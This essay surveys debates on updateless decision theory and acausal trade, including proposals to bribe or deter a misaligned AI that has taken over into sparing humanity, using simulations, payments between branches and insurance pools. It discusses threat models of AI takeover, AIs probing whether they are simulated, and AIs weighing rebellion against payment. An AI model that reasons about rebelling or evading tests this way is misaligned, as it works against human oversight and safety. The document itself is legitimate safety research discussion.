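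Soto doubts that anyone can cleanly separate calculation from observation, and cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp line between truths of logic and truths of experience. Someone who reads a digit of pi off a calculator, for example, seems to be doing both. The reader who proposed the division replied that an agent's designers can draw the line by specifying which channel its observations come through.

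Soto also objects that rivals can exploit an agent that responds to what it works out. In a game of chicken, you and another driver speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If you will swerve once you work out that the other driver never will, she has a reason to become someone who never swerves. You could refuse to take her policy into account, but if you both do that, you crash. When the drivers are programs that can analyse each other, each could compute what the other will do. Soto therefore thinks the question matters mainly for bargaining between AIs, even if nothing like Omega exists. He adds that an agent can't easily fix the problem with a commitment, because it would have to commit before thinking much about what to commit to.

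### Whether non-actual worlds matter

Someone who cares only about the actual world has no reason to pay on tails or on an even digit, unless she thinks she might be Omega's copy. Commenters on Nesov's original post raised the stakes until agreeing to Omega's request became hard to defend. In one version, if the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with everything humanity would want, and it now asks you to destroy this one. Before the toss, an agent with linear utility would have accepted that gamble as readily as the one for money. A participant replied that anyone who seems to face such a choice is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega, but this leaves open what to do if the offer is real.

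A commenter on Soto's post pointed out that refusing is consistent under *sophisticated choice*, a philosophical theory on which you predict what you will do later and plan around it. You foresee that you will refuse on tails, so you never make a plan that you go on to break. Dai replied that before the toss, someone who follows this theory would still turn herself into a person who pays, if she could, so she would prefer to use a different theory even though her choices are consistent.

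Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has become less sure of it. Commenting on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), he said he thought people today cannot commit their descendants to paying for the survival of others. He compared such a commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult will just ignore.

Another participant, Anthony DiGiovanni, asked why Dai would then expect his future self to follow updateless decision theory (UDT) after he no longer wanted to. Dai answered, "I actually no longer fully endorse UDT." He still considers it better than any other specific approach, but he thinks it has many open problems and that someone may find a replacement. If his future self does follow it, he thinks the reason will be that it seems right at the time, not that he made a commitment. He objects even more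 strongly to building the theory into AIs, since they might never abandon it.

DiGiovanni said he intrinsically cares only about the real world. The usual reason for acting as if other worlds mattered is a rule that a person's choices at different times should be consistent, and he sees no independent case for that rule. Following it would mean pretending to have preferences he doesn't have.

Dai found this puzzling. If you care only about the one real world, your later self wants the same thing as you and knows more about which world is real, so you seem to have no reason to overrule it. DiGiovanni's answer refers to Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which you are stranded in a desert and a driver will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him at the cash machine when you arrive. In the desert, you want to be bound to pay, because your survival depends on his prediction.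 At the cash machine, your values are the same but your incentives have changed, because you are already safe and paying would only cost you money.

This is a good answer to Dai's question, but someone could pay the driver and still refuse Omega. The hitchhiker who pays is better off in the actual world than one who would refuse, who dies in the desert, whereas paying Omega on tails leaves a person worse off in the actual world than refusing.

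Another participant in the 2024 discussion rejects talk of commitment. He pays the driver because, standing at the cash machine, he imagines that he would die in the desert if he didn't. In his view, an agent with the right counterfactuals would pay no matter when it thought about the question, without having promised anything. He adds that counterfactuals "don't come with little labels saying 'this branch is the real branch'". This explains how a person could pay without a commitment, but it will not persuade DiGiovanni, who thinks that what matters is which branch is real.

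The same participant has a more practical test for offers about mathematics. He treats Omega as offering to buy a decision that does not depend on a certain fact, even if you know it. On his view, you should accept if Omega pays more than you would gain by using the fact. You lose little by ignoring a distant digit of pi, because hardly anything else depends on it, although you should check that Omega did not pick the digit to suit itself. He would refuse if the fact were closely tied to his ability to reason, and he would be suspicious of any offer that becomes void if you think about it too hard.

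## Payments between branches, and why they may fail if alignment is hard everywhere

Dai and DiGiovanni's disagreement about binding one's future self arose from a practical proposal. If people survive in some branches, they could trade with misaligned AIs in other branches to get them to spare the humans there. The trade would be acausal, because nothing can travel between branches. The survivors would give part of their own universe to the kinds of AI that spare humans, and an AI that had just taken over would spare the humans in its branch because it predicted this gift.

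Dávid Matolcsi set out the proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Later forum posts that link to his include *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025) and *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). The earliest version he knows of is Rolf Nelson's, posted on a message board in 2007. To deter rogue AIs, Nelson proposed that people who managed to build a friendly AI would later simulate rogue ones and shut down those that turned on their makers. A rogue AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to behave.

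*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), an entry on a blog about this idea, compares it to a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. He cannot tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this, and the blogger guesses that Elga himself would not surrender.

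Another entry on the blog lists ways an AI might be impossible to deter. It might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. It might reject the possibility through faulty reasoning, because its builders had programmed it to believe that its world was real, or because it had evolved to act as if it were. The blogger regards all of these as mistakes, since AIs in that position would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. But an AI might also care only about what happens outside any simulation, or aim never to give in to rewards or punishments. The blogger thinks the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying.

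Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, argued against several versions of the idea in his 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. In Matolcsi's summary, Soares argues that people today cannot build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence, and that nobody can persuade an AI to give up half of its universe by offering its simulated copies less than half of another. He also argues that people cannot pay an AI out of what it has just given them, and that a sensible AI would ignore threats to torture simulated AIs. Matolcsi accepts most of this. In his version, people in branches where alignment succeeded pay the AI ten planets in exchange for one.

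### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's scheme works as follows:

1. In a branch where people align their AI, they go on to control a large part of the universe.
2. They use a little of it to simulate societies that are about to build a superintelligent AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world. If no computer simulation is good enough, they can let life evolve on real planets and watch it with tiny robots.
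3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does. To earn a payment, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.
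4. An AI that does all this gets ten planets in the real universe. One that harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real, gets at best a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it values planets linearly and assigns probability *s* to being in one. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets with probability *s* and loses one with probability 1 − *s*. It should therefore spare them if *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

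Matolcsi would pay less if people died during the takeover. He would still pay two planets to an AI that left some people alive and free, or that killed everyone but kept running their minds on a computer. He hoped for a better bargain with an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task, since such an AI might hand power to an aligned successor in return for a guarantee of survival. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Matolcsi's post that other civilisations could make such an AI similar offers, so humanity would have to compete for its concessions. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his proposal would probably not work.

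The scheme also creates simulated people who may suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to have actors or unconscious imitations play the humans. If an AI could tell the difference, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have existed.

As Matolcsi says, a total utilitarian should refuse to give up ten planets in one branch for one planet in another branch of equal measure. The trade appeals to people who value each additional planet less than the last, and who would rather have one inhabited Earth in a lost branch than ten more planets in a branch that already has billions. Dai doubts that people in the far future will feel this way. Extra money is worth less to the rich today partly because they run out of good ways to spend it, but utilitarians who spent their resources on what they ultimately value would not run out.

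Matolcsi's argument requires only a few people to disagree with those utilitarians. But he also accepted a warning from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, that acausal trade could be dangerous and that nobody should firmly commit to it yet.

### What the AI gives up

The planet itself is a small part of what an AI would give up by sparing Earth, and most of the loss would come from delay. The fastest way to colonise the universe might be to turn all of Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that built its factories on Mars instead would start colonising later.

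Matolcsi uses a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord to estimate the loss from the delay. As the universe expands, about three galaxies a year move permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of what is reachable. Alien civilisations could also claim territory during the delay. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken Earth. He concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million of what is reachable.

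That figure is rough. If aliens surrounded us at exactly that distance and everyone expanded at close to the speed of light, a year's delay would move the border half a light year closer on every side. We would lose about three parts in 100 million of the volume inside it. Either way, the loss is small if enough people survive to share it. If the universe were divided equally among the 8 billion people now alive, 80 people's shares would total one part in 100 million.

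Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the AI could lose much more by sparing humanity. While it holds back, the humans might build a rival AI, or something else might go wrong before it has spread beyond Earth. He also expects that the AI would lose a "non-trivial fraction" of the future if it could not turn Earth into an ideal base. Matolcsi replies that an AI may need time to think before it launches probes that it could lose control of. If so, sparing humanity would delay it less. He concedes that his scheme would not stop an AI from killing a great many people if that helped it take over, because ten planets are worth very little compared with a better chance of winning the universe.

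### A 20% chance is not a fifth of the branches

All of this assumes that enough branches survive to pay. A reader of Soares's 2022 post suggested trading with the branches where alignment succeeds, and Soares replied that a 20% chance of success does not mean that 20% of branches succeed. He thought the outcome was probably already "grossly overdetermined", though nobody could tell which way.

Whether alignment gets solved may have the same answer in almost every branch, just as an unknown digit of pi does. A 20% chance of solving alignment could then mean a 20% chance that nearly every branch solves it and an 80% chance that almost none does. If almost none does, there would be hardly anyone to make the payments.

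Soares illustrates how fast the survivors' wealth could shrink. If survival required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors would have 2^−75 of the measure, or about 2.6 × 10^−23. He estimated that even if they gave the AIs everything, they would struggle to buy one star for the people in the lost branches.

Let *m* be the survivors' share of the measure and *N* the number of stars in the reachable universe. Suppose the AIs care about stars in every branch and weight each star by the measure of its branch. If the survivors give up all their stars, the AIs gain *mN* weighted stars. The AIs give up 1 − *m* weighted stars, which is almost exactly 1, if they leave the humans one star in every lost branch. So the survivors can offer enough in exchange only if *m* is greater than about 1/*N*.

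At 2^−75, that requires about 4 × 10^22 stars. Ord's figures imply around 15 billion reachable galaxies, which would contain about 1.5 × 10^21 stars at 100 billion each, so the limit would be 70 coincidences rather than 75. Soares's number was only a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the difference doesn't affect his argument.

The AI may have to give up much more than a star to spare humanity. If doing so delays it by a year and loses it one part in 100 million, the survivors need at least about that share of the measure to compensate it in every lost branch. Since 2^−27 is slightly less than one part in 100 million, 27 coincidences are enough to leave the survivors with too small a share.

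Soares also objected that the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves, and that they wouldn't know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. A commenter on Matolcsi's post supposed that it takes 100 yes-or-no questions to specify what an AI wants. There would then be 2^100 kinds of AI, too many for any civilisation to simulate. Matolcsi answered that each surviving branch could let a quantum device choose which kind to simulate and pay. Across all the surviving branches, each kind would then receive payments about as often as it arises. This answers the objection about variety, but the survivors may still be too few to pay.

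### An illustration with two hypotheses

Invented numbers show how humanity can have a high chance of survival and still be unable to pay. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, and you give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is easy, humanity survives in 95% of branches. If it is hard, humanity survives in one branch in a billion. Sparing humanity means giving up 10^−8 of an AI's resources. Amounts in the table are shares of the total resources across all branches, weighted by measure.

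| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Branches that survive | 95% | one in a billion |
| Cost of sparing humanity in every lost branch | 5 × 10^−10 | 10^−8 |
| Everything the survivors own | 0.95 | 10^−9 |
| Cost as a share of what the survivors own | about 5 × 10^−10 | 10 |

Your overall chance of survival is (0.95 + 10^−9)/2, or about 47.5%. This averages two cases, one where alignment is easy and 95% of branches survive, and one where it is hard and only one in a billion do. The payments would be trivial if nearly half of all branches survived, but that happens in neither case. Survivors would need to pay only about one part in 2 billion of what they own if alignment is easy, but ten times everything they own if it is hard.

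So these payments could raise the share of branches with living humans from 95% to 100% in the easy case, and from about 47.5% to 50% on average. They would remove nearly all the physical risk but leave most or all the logical risk, which is far larger in this example. An AI unsure which case it was in might also hope for payment from the easy case, but that would be a bargain between logical possibilities rather than branches.

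The survivors in the hard case could still get part of what they want by giving up almost everything beyond their own Earth. In return, the AIs could use a quantum device to spare humanity in about a tenth of the lost branches. Someone who cares mainly about how many Earths survive might think the trade worthwhile.

Whether the trade works also depends heavily on how much the AI gives up. If sparing humanity meant giving up only one star in 1.5 × 10^21, humans who survived in just one branch in a billion could compensate the AI with less than a trillionth of their resources. Matolcsi and Soares could therefore agree about the odds of survival and still disagree about the trade because they expect the AI to give up different amounts.

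### Which survivors would pay for us

Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that split off from now on. People in a branch that split from ours 200 years ago could also have written about such a scheme and could run the simulations. Far more of those branches might survive.

Soares replies that the further back a branch split off, the less reason its people have to save us in particular. People in a branch that split off last year include versions of us, who would badly want to save us, but if we are doomed then nearly all of them are too. People in a branch that split off centuries ago have a better chance of surviving, but they also have vastly more lost worlds to help.

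He later explained that 2^−75 was the threshold for affording a star, not an estimate of anyone's chances. His best guess is that if Earth is doomed, even 75 well-chosen quantum events starting today would probably not save it, though he had not thought about this in detail. Such events starting 50 years ago very likely could have saved it, because small random events affect which people are born.

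Matolcsi thought the world was too chaotic for so few branches to escape. For example, war over Taiwan could halt the production of computer chips, or a country could legalise genetic enhancement and produce better alignment researchers. He also argued that Soares's career was evidence against such tiny odds. An accident or illness can stop a researcher from working for months. If losing those months hardly changes the odds, then neither does the work, and Soares would do more good by buying bed nets to prevent malaria.

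Greenblatt turned this into a calculation:

1. Suppose that if Soares had never existed, the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by one in 10 billion. A much smaller effect would make his choice of career strange.
2. Whether he was born depended on a small amount of quantum luck, perhaps 35 years ago.
3. The same luck could produce other people who are as useful.
4. So quantum luck since then can change the risk by at least about one in 10 billion, which is far more than 2^−75.

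Luck over a shorter period could still matter. If a random illness took one week out of Soares's 20-year career, the same reasoning implies that the risk would change by about one in 10 trillion.

Greenblatt admitted that the argument was "a bit messy", because the one in 10 billion is an average over different logical possibilities, but the trade depends on what happens in each. Suppose one researcher lowers the risk by one in 5 billion if alignment is easy and not at all if it is hard. If the two cases are equally likely, the average reduction is one in 10 billion. That is enough to make the career worthwhile, but it doesn't show that luck would save anyone in the hard case.

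Soares answers the question about malaria in a similar way. He works on AI safety for the sake of the worlds where his choices matter, though he doesn't know whether he lives in one. He thinks that the outcome may already be determined is no more reason to give up than living in a fully deterministic universe would be.

Even if Greenblatt is right, one surviving branch in 10 billion leaves little to trade with, as he says. Using the earlier star count, the surviving branch could buy about 150 billion stars for each lost branch, but it could pay for only a hundredth of a one-year delay.

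### Whether the number of simulations matters

Matolcsi first suggested making up for a low chance of survival by running more simulations, until an AI that had taken over would think it was probably in one. He also suggested simulating people less capable than us, so that an AI would suspect that more capable people outside the simulation had solved alignment.

Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in the discussion that an AI that wins can run simulations too. Suppose humanity has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning and would then run a million simulations, which averages out to 1,000. If the AI would run about 100,000 when it wins, only about 1% of the simulations are humanity's on average, and a young AI should mostly ignore them. The AI wins so much more often that it can run far more simulations than humanity on average, even with a tenth as many per win. Bushnaq concluded that humanity's share of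 any bargain should depend on its chance of winning and what it can offer, not on how many copies of the AI it runs.

Soares and Habryka also thought the number of simulations was irrelevant. According to Soares, an AI that cares about the real universe compares what it would gain there with what it would lose, however many simulated copies of it exist. An AI that cares about the experiences of its copies could regard the scheme as a threat and ignore it. Habryka called the simulations mostly a distraction from the trade.

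Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations would not matter to an ideal updateless agent. But he thought the first AI to take over might follow something like causal decision theory, as he believes many people do. Such an AI might respond to the thought that it is probably in a simulation, even if it would never pay Omega. Running a million simulations that each offer a prize of ten planets takes about the same resources as running one that offers 10 million planets, so he would run the million in case it helped. This is a reasonable precaution if simulations take few resources, but it doesn't increase the total resources the survivors have.

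Greenblatt raised a timing problem. A good prediction of what an AI will do might replace a simulation of it, but the AI also has to predict what the survivors will do. Its largest sacrifice under the bargain is sparing humans during and just after its takeover, when it is still new and may predict badly. The survivors would know that it could not have foreseen their choice, so they might see no reason to keep their side of the bargain.

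### The argument Soares withdrew

Soares had also argued that the survivors would waste almost all of their payments. To reward an AI in a lost branch, they must first work out what kinds of AI exist there. They can imagine an enormous number of failed civilisations, most of which never existed in any branch of significant measure. He thought that even after careful research they could easily be left with 1,000 yes-or-no questions they couldn't answer. Only about one payment in 2^1000 would then go to the right kind of AI.

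Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as uncertain, because it can't tell whether physics produced its world or somebody imagined it. He described two AIs that want different things. One is in the real world and the other is in a simulation, but neither knows which one it is in. Each is told that if it gives up a planet, it will get ten planets if it is in the simulation and nothing if it isn't. Both should give one up, even though the simulated AI is not a copy of the real one.

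The two men planned to bet $100 on whether judges would agree with Soares, but Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms. He accepted that survivors could avoid the problem by waiting for real aliens nearby to build a misaligned AI and making the offer to that AI. He also accepted that even if the survivors' guesses varied widely, AIs should take the deal as long as the simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs had the same range of goals as the real ones. Another commenter still thought a superintelligence would notice it was in a simulation. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool, but thought this mattered little if the survivors could deal with real AIs nearby.

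He maintained that hiding from the AI achieves nothing. Aliens who met it could offer it a star for stored copies of the people it had killed. On this view, humanity would perhaps be sold to aliens after an alignment failure, an outcome he expected to be weird rather than nice. He conceded that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation rather than on a whim was not vanishingly small. He had lost an argument about how survivors could find the right AIs to pay, but that did not settle whether there would be enough survivors.

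### Insurance with other civilisations

If too few humans survive to make these payments, aliens might. Greenblatt suggested, as a cautious guess, that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of that on saving other species. That is one part in 100 million of the total, about the share lost to a year's delay.

He also proposed a form of insurance in which all civilisations agree, before they know how good they are at alignment, that those that succeed will spend at least a thousandth of their resources on saving those that fail. Only civilisations that would have kept the agreement could benefit from it. Since they cannot communicate, each would have to reason its way to the agreement alone. Those that succeeded would then have to honour it after learning the outcome.

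Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join a health insurance pool. The other members can see the tumour, so they might help out of kindness, but not because it is a good bargain for them. Greenblatt replied that people would want to join at age ten, before they started smoking. He likened the situation to counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi that anyone could look up. In his view, a civilisation that has worked out that it will succeed should still pay, because the agreement was good before it knew.

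Soares would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker even without having committed to it. Similarly, he expects some competent civilisations to consider how their own histories could have gone wrong and to pay those who would have saved them. These civilisations would have little reason to pay one that was never likely to save anyone.

The two also disagreed about how closely the members' fates are linked. Greenblatt thought that even if the facts about alignment were quite bad, more than 0.1% of civilisations that look about as competent as ours would keep control of their universes. In the two-hypothesis model, if 0.1% of civilisations survived in the hard case, they could provide the 10^−8 needed for each of the others with about one part in 100,000 of their own resources. A premium of a thousandth would be 100 times what is needed.

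But if only one in a billion civilisations survived, the pool would be as short of resources as humanity is alone. Soares thinks the failures may be "hypercorrelated". Much of the probability he gives to our dying comes from cases where a far more competent civilisation could solve alignment but nothing like Earth comes close. In those cases, a pool of civilisations like ours would be little better off than the branches of humanity since 12,000 years ago. The far more competent civilisations would have the resources to help, but they would have had little need for insurance.

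He added that distant members of the pool might use fewer resources by simulating the people they wanted to rescue than by paying an AI to spare them. He gave "oblivion" as his top suggestion for what readers should expect after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level.

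## Bargains between the case where alignment is easy and the case where it is hard

Bargains between branches fail if almost no branch survives to honour them, but nobody yet knows whether that is our situation. Soares, commenting on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes someone who is evenly divided on whether "the underlying facts of computer science" let civilisation bumble its way to an aligned AI or leave it nowhere near capable of building one.

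That uncertainty could be the basis of a bargain, with the difficulty of alignment as a logical coin. If alignment is easy, humanity gives a little of what it owns to the AI that would have taken over had alignment been hard. If alignment is hard, the AI spares humanity. Whichever side makes the concession gets nothing back, just like someone who pays Omega on tails. Each side agrees because the policy looked good before either knew how hard alignment was.

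The two-hypothesis example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates how little humanity would need to give up. Alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Humanity survives in 95% of branches if it is easy and in one in a billion if it is hard, and an AI that spares humanity gives up 10^−8 of its resources.

1. If alignment is hard, the AIs give up 10^−8 of all resources. Judged beforehand, their expected cost is 1/2 × 10^−8 = 5 × 10^−9.
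2. If alignment is easy, humanity hands over a share *f* of the 0.95 it owns. Judged beforehand, this is worth 1/2 × 0.95 × *f* to the AIs.
3. The two amounts are equal when *f* is about 1.05 × 10^−8, or one part in 95 million. An AI with linear utility should accept anything above that.

In this bargain, humanity hands over resources only in the easy case, where it is rich, which avoids the earlier problem of survivors in the hard case owing ten times everything they owned.

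| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Branches with living humans, no bargain | 95% | one in a billion |
| Branches with living humans, with the bargain | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Humanity's share of resources, no bargain | 95% | one in a billion |
| Humanity's share of resources, with the bargain | 94.999999% | about one in a billion |

If both sides keep the bargain, the chance that humans die out in nearly every branch falls from 50% to almost zero. The average share of branches with living humans rises from 47.5% to 97.5%, and trades between branches could save humans in most of the remaining ones.

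But the bargain hardly changes who controls the universe's resources. If alignment is hard, humans keep Earth and the AIs keep nearly everything else. The bargain raises expected utility from 0.487 to 0.987 if utility is the square root of the share of branches with living humans, but leaves it at 0.487 if utility is the square root of humanity's share of resources. Habryka thinks losing humanity's future would be vastly worse than the deaths of a few billion people, so on his view most of the loss would remain.

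### Sharing the universe

A larger bargain could protect humanity's share of resources too. *Even if we lose, we win* illustrates the idea with Alice and Bob, who each have $10 and value money logarithmically. A fair coin decides who gets another $10. Each values this gamble the same as having $14.14 for certain. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser $5, each has $15 for certain, so both are better off.

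The post applies this to a 10% chance of alignment. An aligned AI and a paperclip-maximising AI with logarithmic utility would each devote 10% of their universe to human values and 90% to paperclips. One commenter objected that the total devoted to human values stays the same, so "even if we win we lose". The author replied that this is how insurance works, since a policyholder gives up some expected money to gain expected utility.

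In the two-hypothesis example, the corresponding deal would give humanity 47.5% of resources in both cases. With square-root utility in resources, humanity's expected utility would rise from 0.487 to 0.689, and an AI with the same kind of utility function would go from 0.612 to 0.725. The deal would remove the logical risk to humanity's resources as well as to its survival. However, the post says its argument holds only if the uncertainty about alignment is environmental rather than logical. Extending the argument to a logical coin requires an AI that will give up half the universe for the sake of a case it may have proved impossible.

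### How the AI's attitude to risk changes the price

An AI with diminishing marginal utility gains more from the bargain than an AI with linear utility, because it receives resources in the case where it would otherwise have few. Suppose the AI's goals get 5% of all resources if alignment is easy, from the branches humanity loses, and nearly 100% if alignment is hard. With square-root utility, the AI values a small amount of extra resources in the easy case about 4.5 times as much as the same amount in the hard case. It will therefore spare humanity in exchange for fewer resources than a linear AI would.

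The table lists the smallest share of its resources that humanity would have to give up in the easy case. The AI's utility depends on *x*, its share of all resources.

| AI's utility | AI gives "hard" 50% | AI gives "hard" 90% | AI gives "hard" 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | one part in 425 million | one part in 47 million | one part in 4.3 million |
| *x* | one part in 95 million | one part in 11 million | one part in 960,000 |
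| *x*² | one part in 4.8 million | one part in 530,000 | one part in 48,000 |

An AI in the bottom row would rather gamble on owning everything than have a steady share. *Even if we lose, we win* concludes that such an AI would not trade at all, but it assumes that the trade leaves the AI's expected resources unchanged. Humanity could instead offer a trade that increases them. This would be easy here because sparing one planet takes so few resources, but humanity could not offer equally good odds in exchange for half the universe.

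People might also be able to influence an AI's attitude to risk when they train it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends training AIs to have sharply diminishing utility in money and computing power. Its main example is an AI with utility 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars. This AI's utility can never exceed 1, so it would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Paid as a wage, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, which may still be affordable.

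Such an AI would be very easy to bargain with over the difficulty of alignment. If it gets the universe when alignment is hard and nothing when alignment is easy, its expected utility is 0.5. A reliable promise of $394 in the easy case raises this to 0.99. Before knowing whether alignment is easy or hard, it would even agree to keep only $1,000 in the hard case in return for $1,000 in the easy case. Humanity could then end up with almost the entire universe in both cases.

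The AI's attitude to risk matters much less once it knows it will win. Forethought says its payments work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. An AI that has proved alignment hard and taken over the world no longer faces a gamble. It would lose almost no utility by leaving humans a planet, or even most of the universe, but it would have a strong reason to kill them if they might overthrow it. It would keep the bargain for the payment's sake only if it chose as if it were still unsure.

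The AI must also care about what happens in the other case. Forethought considers running copies of an AI that are indifferent to money paid to other copies. An AI like that would gain nothing from a payment to a counterpart in a world where alignment is easy, so it could not be bargained with in this way, even if it were an excellent employee.

Forethought's calculation of what an AI would accept uses a single probability of successful rebellion and does not separate shared risks from independent ones. The distinction doesn't matter to an AI that cares only about its own wealth. But suppose an AI has square-root utility in the total resources that AIs like it control across all branches. If each rebellion has an independent 50% chance of success, about half will succeed, so the total is nearly certain and the AI has little reason to accept a small payment instead. If the rebellions all succeed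 or all fail together, the total is uncertain and the AI should want insurance. Such an AI would be more interested in a bargain over the difficulty of alignment than in an ordinary wage.

### Where the AI's odds come from

The two sides don't need identical starting credences for the small bargain. An AI that values resources linearly and gives easy alignment only a one-in-a-million chance would want about 1% of humanity's resources in the easy case. Humanity could give that much, and would run out of resources only if the AI's credence in easy alignment fell below about one in 95 million.

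Larger bargains are more sensitive to the AI's credence that alignment is hard. Suppose humanity wants a tenth of the universe if alignment is hard. An AI that values resources linearly and thinks the two cases equally likely would ask in return for about 10.5% of humanity's resources if alignment is easy. If its credence in hard alignment were 90%, it would ask for 95%, and at a slightly higher credence it would ask for more than humanity has.

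It is unclear which credence the AI should use. People argued about the difficulty of alignment long before they could build a superintelligent AI, but the AI may first consider the question after it has taken over, and its takeover is strong evidence that alignment is hard. If it begins at even odds and knows that misaligned AIs win in 5% of branches in the easy case and nearly all in the hard case, it should now be about 95% confident that alignment is hard. At that credence, a linear AI would want one part in 4.8 million instead of one part in 95 million. As it proves more, the amount it would want rises without limit.

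An AI could have been uncertain earlier, though. Forethought points out that a very powerful AI was once a weaker one in training, and may have suspected then that its training would fail or that an apparent chance to escape was a test. If people could reach an agreement with it at that stage, it could later refer back to a time when it was actually uncertain, but the weaker AI would still have to bind the stronger one.

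### Keeping the bargain once the answer is known

An AI that has proved that alignment is hard faces the same choice as someone whom Omega asks for $100 because a digit of pi is even. It will keep its side of the bargain only if it is updateless about what it has calculated.

Humanity faces the same test if alignment is easy, and may find it harder than giving up resources to save people in other branches. Matolcsi describes this as bailing out "our brothers in less fortunate worlds". In the easy case, survivors would be giving up resources for a rescue that nobody needed, because although some branches still fail, the billions of people whom the AI would have spared had alignment been hard don't exist anywhere.

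Some participants in the discussion of *Even if we lose, we win* expect any superintelligence to adopt a decision theory that allows such trades, because it would get more of what it wants. Another replied that an AI that starts with causal decision theory would instead change to a theory known as "Son of CDT". Such an AI would change itself only in ways whose effects it liked, and no change can cause the other side to keep its part of the bargain in a case that is already false, so the AI would have no reason to start honouring this bargain. One who held the first view accepted the point about causal decision theory but expected AIs to learn something better from human habits such as voting.

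James Faville, who joined Soares and Greenblatt's argument about insurance, suggests that each side should ignore some of what it knows. He imagines an aligned AI, rather than people today, making the trade for humanity. Its partners could take into account every physical fact about our history up to roughly the present, but would ignore some of the logical facts that determine which kind of AI a civilisation with that history builds. They would then use the chance of success that seemed reasonable beforehand, rather than the tiny share of branches in which humanity survives if alignment is hard.

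Soares worries about offers that require someone to ignore a fact closely tied to their ability to reason. Faville answers that a civilisation's competence may be closely tied to how its members think but need not be tied to how its aligned AI thinks, so the AI can ignore how competent the civilisation is, much as it could ignore the value of a digit of pi.

This answer is less convincing for the misaligned AI, which needs to know how hard alignment is to build successors that share its goals. The AI could use that knowledge to build them but ignore it when deciding whether to spare humanity. But Matolcsi notes that an AI that wants to change its own goals reliably has to solve something like the alignment problem for itself. If alignment is hard even for a superintelligence, the AI might intend to keep the bargain but be unable to guarantee that its successors will.

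The two sides must also predict each other. Alice and Bob can do this by reading each other's source code, but if alignment is hard, nobody wrote the code of the aligned AI that was supposed to keep humanity's promise. The misaligned AI has to suppose that alignment is easy, which it knows is false, and work out what AI people would have built and whether that AI would have kept the promise.

Humanity has a similar difficulty deciding which AIs to pay. For payments between branches, Matolcsi suggested that survivors could simulate how people come to build misaligned AIs, and so reward each kind about as often as it arises. But the AIs that would have won if alignment were hard may differ from the few that win when it is easy. If people underestimate how common one kind would have been by a factor of a thousand, that kind gets a thousandth of what it should. To satisfy a linear AI of that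 kind, humanity would have to raise its total payments to about one part in 95,000.

Faville still expects many AIs to be interested. An AI that is not looking for insurance should be glad to deal with risk-averse partners who may turn out not to exist, because they offer very good terms. Someone looking for insurance might instead insist on a partner who exists, since they want to be safe in the actual world. He gives a 30% chance that some kind of insurance trade substantially saves humanity from a misaligned AI, if nothing that takes fewer resources does. He says the trade could fail if the AI has better uses for its resources, if the search for partners takes too many of them, or if AIs built on Earth are not updateless.

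### Whether people today can bind their successors

Dai doubted that people today can bind their successors, and illustrated this with a child's vow about comic books. His doubt applies to this bargain too. Matolcsi conceded that no truly binding commitment is possible, but argued that the comparison helps his case. He thinks a child who solemnly promised to spend one part in 100 million of any future fortune on action figures would usually keep the promise as a rich adult.

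The amount is small, since someone with $1 billion would owe $10. Dai answered that an adult might pay out of moral uncertainty, feeling that he might owe something to his former self, but that people in the far future probably won't feel this way. Dai also expects them to value resources more linearly, so one part in 100 million would matter more to them than $10 matters to a billionaire.

Matolcsi wants to make a promise because he expects his feelings to change. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems obviously worthwhile. A million years after a safe outcome, he might have become a total utilitarian and see only a bad trade. He worries that his later self will conclude this if he merely promises to think carefully about the question later. He therefore considered promising to go through with the scheme if it has no serious new drawbacks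 and the costs and benefits still look roughly as they did in 2024.

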